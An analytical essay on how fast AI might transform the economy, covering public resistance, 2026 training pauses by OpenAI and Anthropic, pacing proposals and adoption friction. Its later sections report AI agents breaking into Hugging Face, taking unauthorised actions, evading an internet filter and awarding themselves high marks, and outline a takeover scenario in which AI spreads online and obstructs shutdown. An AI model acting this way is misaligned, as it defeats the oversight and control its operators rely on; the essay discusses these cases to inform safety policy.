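Nuclear power shows that public resistance is more effective when opponents have more chances to intervene. Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf but never opened it, because 50.5 percent of voters rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum. France decided on its programme centrally in 1974, gave opponents few chances to intervene, and built enough reactors to supply about 70 percent of its electricity.

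In the United States, opponents could challenge each nuclear plant at hearings and in court. Delay alone could be ruinous. If a utility has borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent interest and the finished plant sits idle for five years, it owes $1.6 billion before selling any power. No reactor that an American utility ordered after the mid-1970s started up until 2023. But protest was only one cause of this gap. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after 1973, interest rates were high, and utilities were cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

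Genetically modified crops spread quickly where farmers could buy the seed. The share of American soybean land planted with herbicide-tolerant varieties rose from 17 percent in 1997 to 68 percent in 2001. On a logistic curve, that is a growth rate of about 0.58 a year, a little over half the rate for hybrid corn in Iowa. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. European shoppers saw little benefit from crops that mainly saved farmers money, and governments that opposed them could block or stall approval.

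Europe kept genetically modified crops out of its fields, but its livestock eat large amounts of soy imported from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, most of it genetically modified. AI services could cross borders even more easily, because a company can run a model in one country for customers in another.

### Resistance to AI

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. Ten percent were more excited, and most of the rest felt both equally. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Gallup's question mentioned no drawback to the rules except slower development, so the result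 probably overstates how firmly people would support a slowdown that left them worse off.

Opinion has more effect where people hold a veto. About 45,000 dockworkers on America's Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and their next contract, which runs until 2030, bars fully automated equipment. It allows partly automated cranes if employers guarantee jobs alongside them. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Studios cannot treat AI text as a writer's work or force writers to use AI, but writers may use it if the studio agrees. Both contracts limit how employers use automation but still allow some of it.

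Employers can also pay workers to stop resisting automation. In 1960 West Coast dockworkers accepted mechanisation in return for a $29 million fund for pensions and guaranteed pay. A similar bargain over AI would be harder to arrange for office workers, who rarely belong to a union and can't shut down a port by striking.

Employment laws have done less to slow AI. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Lucas Wright and colleagues found only 18 published audits among the 391 employers they checked in *Null Compliance* (2024). Since January 2026 Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to tell workers when they use it. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. None of these measures would prevent a firm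 from replacing a worker with AI.

Data centres are much easier for local opponents to obstruct, because a council can refuse land, water or a permit. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the opposition "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opposition helped block and another $46 billion that it helped delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

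When a data centre is blocked, developers sometimes redesign it or build elsewhere. After Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025, its developer pursued the same site outside the city limits, with a cooling system that needed much less water. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, part of the industry moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor, where developers built heavily.

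The effect of resistance on takeoff depends on whether it slows the building of AI or its use. A dockworkers' contract slows use but doesn't stop a laboratory from training a better model. Losing a data centre could slow both, but the company chooses how to divide its remaining computing power. Suppose it planned ten units, four for research and six for customers, and opposition cuts the total to eight. If it protects research, research continues as planned and customers lose a third of their supply. Opposition to data centres may therefore delay economic takeoff before it delays capability takeoff, although lost sales will eventually reduce the money available for research.

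### What the developers paused

In July 2026 a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. Anthropic announced its own pause soon afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links this pause to two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

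OpenAI paused more work in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead tied the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

In its latest delay, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if its safety work isn't good enough by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities.

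| | What stopped | Length | Trigger | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack | GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents of unauthorised action | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September |
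| **OpenAI, September** | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it trusted new safeguards | An agent that evaded an internet filter, or the probing of government sites | GPT-6.2 followed in the autumn |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | Smaller experiments and sales of existing models |

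OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding a model from customers slows its adoption but does not necessarily slow research, because the company may still use the model internally. Delaying pretraining therefore matters more for capability takeoff than delaying a release.

The pauses were all short relative to the year's progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, even with its summer pause. The pauses may have limited this acceleration, but they did not reverse it.

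Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. It adds that the company had told investors on 26 October, before its share sale, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Part of the later announcement was therefore not new. But, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay itself is probably real.

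UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and plans to move more than 100 others. Those people can't do both jobs, so the transfer could slow capability research for longer than a six-week delay would.

### From a pause to a speed limit

Proposals for "pacing" aim to slow the rate at which new models arrive, not just delay the next one. The AI Daily Brief describes an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to deliberately slow development. Critics wondered why people who could stop the work themselves were asking the government to do it. The signatories' best answer is that one company's staff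 can't slow another company.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting in September: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time, but he believed an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinating among companies in democracies, and, where verification is possible, making agreements with authoritarian governments.

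In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement, and limits on the most capable models. He still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

The limit on self-improvement would affect takeoff most directly. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, explains that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait that doesn't apply to safety work.

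Suppose each new model takes six months to develop with the help of the last, and the law adds a three-month wait. The cycle grows to nine months, and progress slows to two thirds of its earlier speed. If AI later cuts development time to one month, the same wait stretches the cycle to four months, and progress runs at a quarter of the speed it would have reached without the rule. The rule would therefore slow progress much more during an intelligence explosion than it does today, which makes it a practical version of the minimum cycle time in Ord's analysis. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. A company could also present research on new abilities as safety work to qualify for the exemption, so an outside judge needs to decide what qualifies.

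In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than how fast it develops. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, companies would have to prove their safeguards before moving to a higher capability level, and OpenAI suggests measuring capability by how accurately a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this measure differently. UA.News also notes that OpenAI doesn't say what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei, by contrast, wants regulators to be able to block a model.

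### Governments and a joint commitment

President Trump has opposed a mandatory slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists his resistance among the obstacles, along with profit and competition from China. On 29 September he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

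The administration met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to appoint external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These are the firmest joint commitments so far, but they concern monitoring and do not require any company to train models more slowly.

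British prime minister Andy Burnham has proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", that would require human control, transparency and independent assessment, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt it in November 2027, but has conceded that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

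Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed creating a standards body before Amodei's first essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. But competitors who agree to produce less may be breaking antitrust law, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem.

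David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to their own advantage. He argues that large laboratories can afford audits while makers of many small models can't. This is a good objection to applying the rules widely, but a weaker one to rules that cover only the most powerful models. Amodei intends the narrower version, although he leaves regulators to decide which models it covers. Companies may also have a financial reason to want a slower race, since each new model costs more than the last. Outsiders therefore have reason to inspect their proposals closely, though a rule that benefits Anthropic can still reduce the danger.

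### Would restraint hand the lead to someone else?

The main objection to slowing down is that competitors will not do the same. Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, and possibly half of a lead over an American rival. It would also achieve little if a less careful company overtook the one that paused.

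Leaders influence how fast their followers move, because rivals copy published methods, train on the answers of better models, and raise money by pointing to what the leader has achieved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader is nine months ahead and halves its pace for a year. In that year it makes as much progress as it used to make in six months. If the follower keeps its full pace, it makes twelve months of progress, and the lead shrinks to three months. If half of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, the follower makes only nine months of progress, and the lead shrinks to six. So even a follower that copies a great deal gains ground when only the leader slows down, and a company or country that slowed down alone for long enough would lose its lead.

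Coordination removes much of this problem among American companies because one government can bind them all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and supports tighter chip controls to protect that lead. Such controls slow China too, but they could also make it less willing to join an agreement. Without an agreement, a lead of six to twelve months leaves room for only a short slowdown.

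An agreement with China would need a way to verify compliance. In June, Anthropic compared a possible pause to treaties on nuclear missiles and said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Inspectors could look for large training runs because they need many chips and a lot of power. Better algorithms are much harder to detect, and a company could keep improving them on a modest number of chips while its largest training run was paused.

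Christiano's case for slowing down now doesn't require a long pause. As he and Wiblin present it, developers should probably slow down until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later, when it matters more. Christiano also recognises the risks of abstaining from AI while others use it, according to BetaKit. A short slowdown would make a longer one possible if companies used it to set up inspections and a legal way to coordinate. If they only wait, they will face the same race afterwards, with newer chips and no better means of stopping.

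## What could make adoption fast after all

In June 2026 the venture capitalist Sarah Guo and Chris Painter, who works at METR, disagreed about how slow diffusion would affect a fast takeoff. Guo thinks it would make even a fast takeoff look less discontinuous, while Painter thinks a real superintelligence would overcome the physical limits that slow things down. Guo's view holds only if friction stays strong as AI improves and AI's most important effects come through ordinary adoption. For Painter to be right, intelligence must quickly produce factories, robots and experiments, so that better plans can shorten waits that now seem fixed.

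Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, in Planned Obsolescence, compares the fast and slow views of what would happen if AI could do all of scientists' thinking by 2028. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, software alone makes AI vastly superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries of inventions arrive in months or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines to automate the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. People would see the change coming, but it would still take only years. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but don't worry about it expect neither scenario.

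### Laboratories adopt first

An AI company can use a new model in its own research before the model has any customers. The effect on the economy may be invisible at first. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 20,000 researchers and engineers, and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. That is like adding 180,000 people to an American workforce of about 170 million, an increase of roughly 0.1 percent, which is too small to notice in the growth figures.

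Something like this has already begun. In autumn 2026 METR judged that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, while only about a quarter of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. Of the ways to avoid friction, this one has the best evidence. But it speeds up capability, and hospitals and courts still have to adopt what the laboratories produce.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay by an OpenAI employee, objects to treating all use of AI in AI research as dangerous. Developers have long used AI to improve AI. The essay argues that laws should prevent AI from controlling the development of its successors with little human oversight. That distinction is useful for deciding what to forbid but helps little in predicting takeoff speed, since AI could make research much faster even under close human supervision.

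### AI that does the work of adoption

Much of the friction that slows adoption is work that AI is getting better at doing, such as connecting a new tool to old records, rewriting procedures, training staff and filing paperwork. In August 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company's coding assistant had cut the time needed to upgrade an application to a newer version of the programming language Java from about 50 developer-days to a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years. These are Amazon's own figures for a product it sells, and upgrades are unusually easy to automate because tests show whether the program still works.

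Cheaper installation could lead many firms to adopt AI at once. Suppose a clinic would gain $100,000 a year from an AI system that costs $500,000 to connect to its records. The owner would need five years to recover the money, so she declines. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000, she would recover it in six months. Thousands of clinics might have similar costs and gains, and change their minds in the same year.

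The wait for committees, insurers and regulators is harder to shorten, just as faster research doesn't shorten the years of drug trials. If cheaper installation leads hospitals to file three times as many applications, the queue will grow unless the regulator uses AI too. Still, AI that does the work of adoption is the most serious problem for Guo's position, because part of the friction then weakens as AI improves.

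### New firms in place of old ones

Uber began carrying passengers in New York in May 2011. By July 2017 it provided more rides a day than the city's yellow cabs, about 289,000 compared with 277,000, without anyone having to persuade the old taxi owners to reorganise. The price of a medallion, the permit that a yellow cab needs, fell from more than $1 million in 2014 to around $200,000 in 2018.

New firms usually displace existing ones slowly. American firms less than a year old employ only about 2 percent of private-sector workers, so ordinary turnover would take decades to replace the existing firms. A firm built around AI might grow much faster, because it can add capacity by renting chips instead of hiring. If it starts with 0.1 percent of a market and triples its sales every year, it has 2.7 percent after three years, when its rivals could still reasonably ignore it, and 73 percent after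 six.

New firms still have to obey their industry's rules. Uber grew because New York let it operate under a different set of licences, and new firms in law or medicine can't count on the same treatment. New firms will probably displace established ones fastest in software, advertising and other work that customers can buy from anyone.

### Competitors and armies

In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so compelling that banning it only ensures "that someone else will get them first" (quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog, Noahpinion).

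Armies at war adopt technology quickly because an enemy punishes delay. Ukraine made roughly 800,000 drones in 2023 and about 2 million in 2024, the year it also created a separate branch of its forces to fly them. In peacetime, without that pressure, armies can be as slow as anyone. The United States chose the builder of its F-35 fighter in 2001 and approved full-rate production in 2024.

According to Cotra, AI might create that pressure without a war. If a six-month lead in AI turned into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the country ahead could impose its will on everyone else, so rival governments could not safely wait. A government might also skip development by stealing a model. Christiano told Patel that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The government would still need enough chips to run the stolen model.

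Courts, public schools and city councils face far less competitive pressure than companies do, because no rival can take over their work. Competition is therefore more likely to push the fast parts of the economy further ahead than to speed up the slow ones.

### War production and vaccines

American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Car makers stopped civilian production in February 1942 and switched to engines, tanks and bombers. US output grew by 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943, the fastest growth in the official annual figures. It rose by 78 percent over the four years to 1943, so even this mobilisation fell short of the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. The mobilisation also began with about 15 percent of the workforce unemployed, and a country can gain output from putting idle workers back to work only once.

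Individual factories took longer to reach high output than the totals suggest. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and completed only 56 bombers there in 1942. The plant reached one bomber an hour in 1944.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how long a delay can follow an invention. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and testing took most of the rest of the year. Distribution was then fast. In the twelve months after Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, health workers around the world gave more than 8 billion doses, and over half of all people received at least one, though fewer than one in ten did in low-income countries.

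| | American war production | Covid-19 vaccines | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgency** | Almost universal after December 1941 | Felt by most governments | Strong in AI companies and some armed forces, weak in most firms |
| **Money** | The government bought the weapons and paid for many of the factories | Governments ordered doses before trials had finished | Huge private spending on chips and models, little public money to help users reorganise |
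| **Rules** | Officials rationed materials and halted civilian car production | Regulators reviewed results as they arrived | Europe has postponed some rules; licences and liability are mostly unchanged |
| **Goal** | Weapons that officials could specify and count | A vaccine that passed a defined trial | Different in every workplace |

AI can spread more easily than manufactured goods because copying software needs no assembly line. It mainly lacks a single buyer with a clear goal, which an emergency could provide. If a government came to see AI as decisive in a war, it could pay for adoption and suspend rules within months. Forecasts based on the adoption of electric motors or office software therefore hold only as long as nobody declares such an emergency.

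### When unused ability is released

Before 2020, Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, paid for video appointments mainly when rural patients travelled to a clinic to make the call. Officials lifted most of these limits in March 2020. Medicare patients had about 840,000 remote appointments in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. Fear of infection drove much of the increase, but the increase could be so fast only because doctors and patients already had cameras, phones and internet connections.

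AI could build up a similar reserve. Suppose the share of an office's work that AI can do grows by eight percentage points a year, and each year the office closes half of the gap between that share and the share it uses AI for. In one case the office faces no barriers, and in the other a rule prevents any use until the end of year 5.

| End of year | Work AI could do | Work AI does, no rule | Work AI does, rule until end of year 5 |
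|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 24% | 17% | 0% |
| **5** | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| **6** | 48% | 40% | 24% |
| **7** | 56% | 48% | 40% |
| **8** | 64% | 56% | 52% |

Without the rule, the office never changes by more than eight points in a year. With the rule, it changes little for five years and then jumps 24 points, even though AI's ability grows steadily throughout.

A whole economy would jump like this only if many sectors lost an obstacle at the same time. If hospitals lose theirs in 2029, banks in 2031 and courts in 2036, the total may look quite smooth. In Noahpinion's account, a technology usually becomes worth adopting in one place, quickly raises productivity there, and then has little more to add, which produces many "little local Singularities". Removing an obstacle that most sectors share, such as unreliable models or the cost of integration, could bring change everywhere at once. Slow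 diffusion can therefore make a takeoff look smoother for years, as Guo expects, and more abrupt later.

### Dangers that need no adoption

An AI can raise productivity in a thousand hospitals only if all of them adopt it, but one careless laboratory or malicious user may be enough for it to do enormous harm.

Christiano made the fullest case for this in three lectures and an interview in November 2026. He begins with how training can teach models to cheat. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to cheat, and penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, according to Christiano and Wiblin. He treats the July attack on Hugging Face as a small version of what could follow. In less than a week, the agents in effect took control of parts of OpenAI's internal system and began awarding themselves high marks, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de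 la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026).

Unlike in a real takeover attempt, the agents in July did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano asks what the same failure would look like with the systems of 2028. In his scenario, AI takes control of a company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, and each gain makes the next easier. People might agree too late to shut it down, especially if AI disrupted their attempts to coordinate. He raises this difficulty in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

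Christiano also disputes that AI has to learn each field by working in it, an assumption behind much of the case for slow progress. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people little chance of controlling it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that Christiano might have described nearly the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

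Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within a year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent, but says no quantitative model supports any such number. The early steps of his scenario, hacking and persuasion, require only computers and people who use them. The later steps may require more, because he also expects AI to gain an advantage from drones and robots. If few robots exist, AI would have few to seize and would still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. Slow adoption would give people some protection at that stage, unless AI could get enough people to do the work.

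Smith's main fear is viruses designed by AI. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, he sees a substantial chance that such viruses, released by a lone person, a cult or a rogue AI, will kill most people within a decade or two. Making one would still take laboratory skill, which is partly the kind of unwritten knowledge that slows AI elsewhere, but an attacker would need to succeed only once.

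### Control and resilience

In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says bottlenecks will delay AI's effects, "both good and bad", for decades. That is too broad, because he and Kapoor accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their better argument is that people can keep control of AI and limit the damage when control fails.

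*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, applies that view to the Hugging Face attack. It argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, but that OpenAI hadn't used them adequately. It accepts that those methods won't be enough for more capable agents. It calls for more research on control, usable tools based on what researchers already know, changes inside companies so that staff use those tools, and legal liability for what a company's agents do. It is cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, control can keep pace with agents' abilities.

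The incident supports both sides. OpenAI could have prevented it with simple precautions, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But one of the world's leading AI companies still failed to take those precautions, and Christiano's scenario requires only one such failure with a much stronger system.

To counter misuse, AI as Normal Technology recommends resilience, meaning defences that limit the harm no matter who has the technology. Its article *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that restricting access to powerful models delays misuse by at most a few months, because open models and paid access spread similar abilities quickly. Nuclear controls work better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and AI has no equally scarce ingredient.

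Suppose a dangerous ability becomes widely available six months after the first model has it, and defenders need two years to prepare. They would be exposed for 18 months. Delaying the ability's spread by three months would cut that to 15, while preparing twice as fast would cut it to six. Improving resilience helps more in this example, but defences also take time to spread. Hospitals must update their computers, and public agencies must buy and learn to use new defences, so everything that slows the adoption of useful AI also slows protection against dangerous AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves blame a sclerotic federal government for the lack of investment in resilience so far. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more broadly that an intelligence explosion would require decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them.

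### Is the explosion the right thing to argue about?

Smith argues that if AI sets off an intelligence explosion once it reaches some level of ability, developers will reach that level sooner or later, and slowing progress would only delay it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe governments could arrange one. He also doesn't expect safety research to keep up once an explosion starts. Even without an explosion, he adds, progress at today's rate would make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

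The philosopher Dan Williams leans towards the sceptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he argues that their best arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale, not about where AI is heading. He considers none of these arguments decisive, so he thinks governments and voters have to allow for the possibility that the believers are right.

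Smith's argument against slowing down is weaker than his argument for worrying about steady progress. He treats a slowdown as only a postponement, but a mandatory wait between models, such as Amodei proposes, would also slow the explosion. Smith could fairly reply that such a rule fails if one capable country ignores it. Even a postponement has value if people use the time, and Smith concedes that a few extra years are worth something. Fist and Khan, whose essay he published, recommend that the United States prepare now for a possible slowdown of automated AI research, starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.
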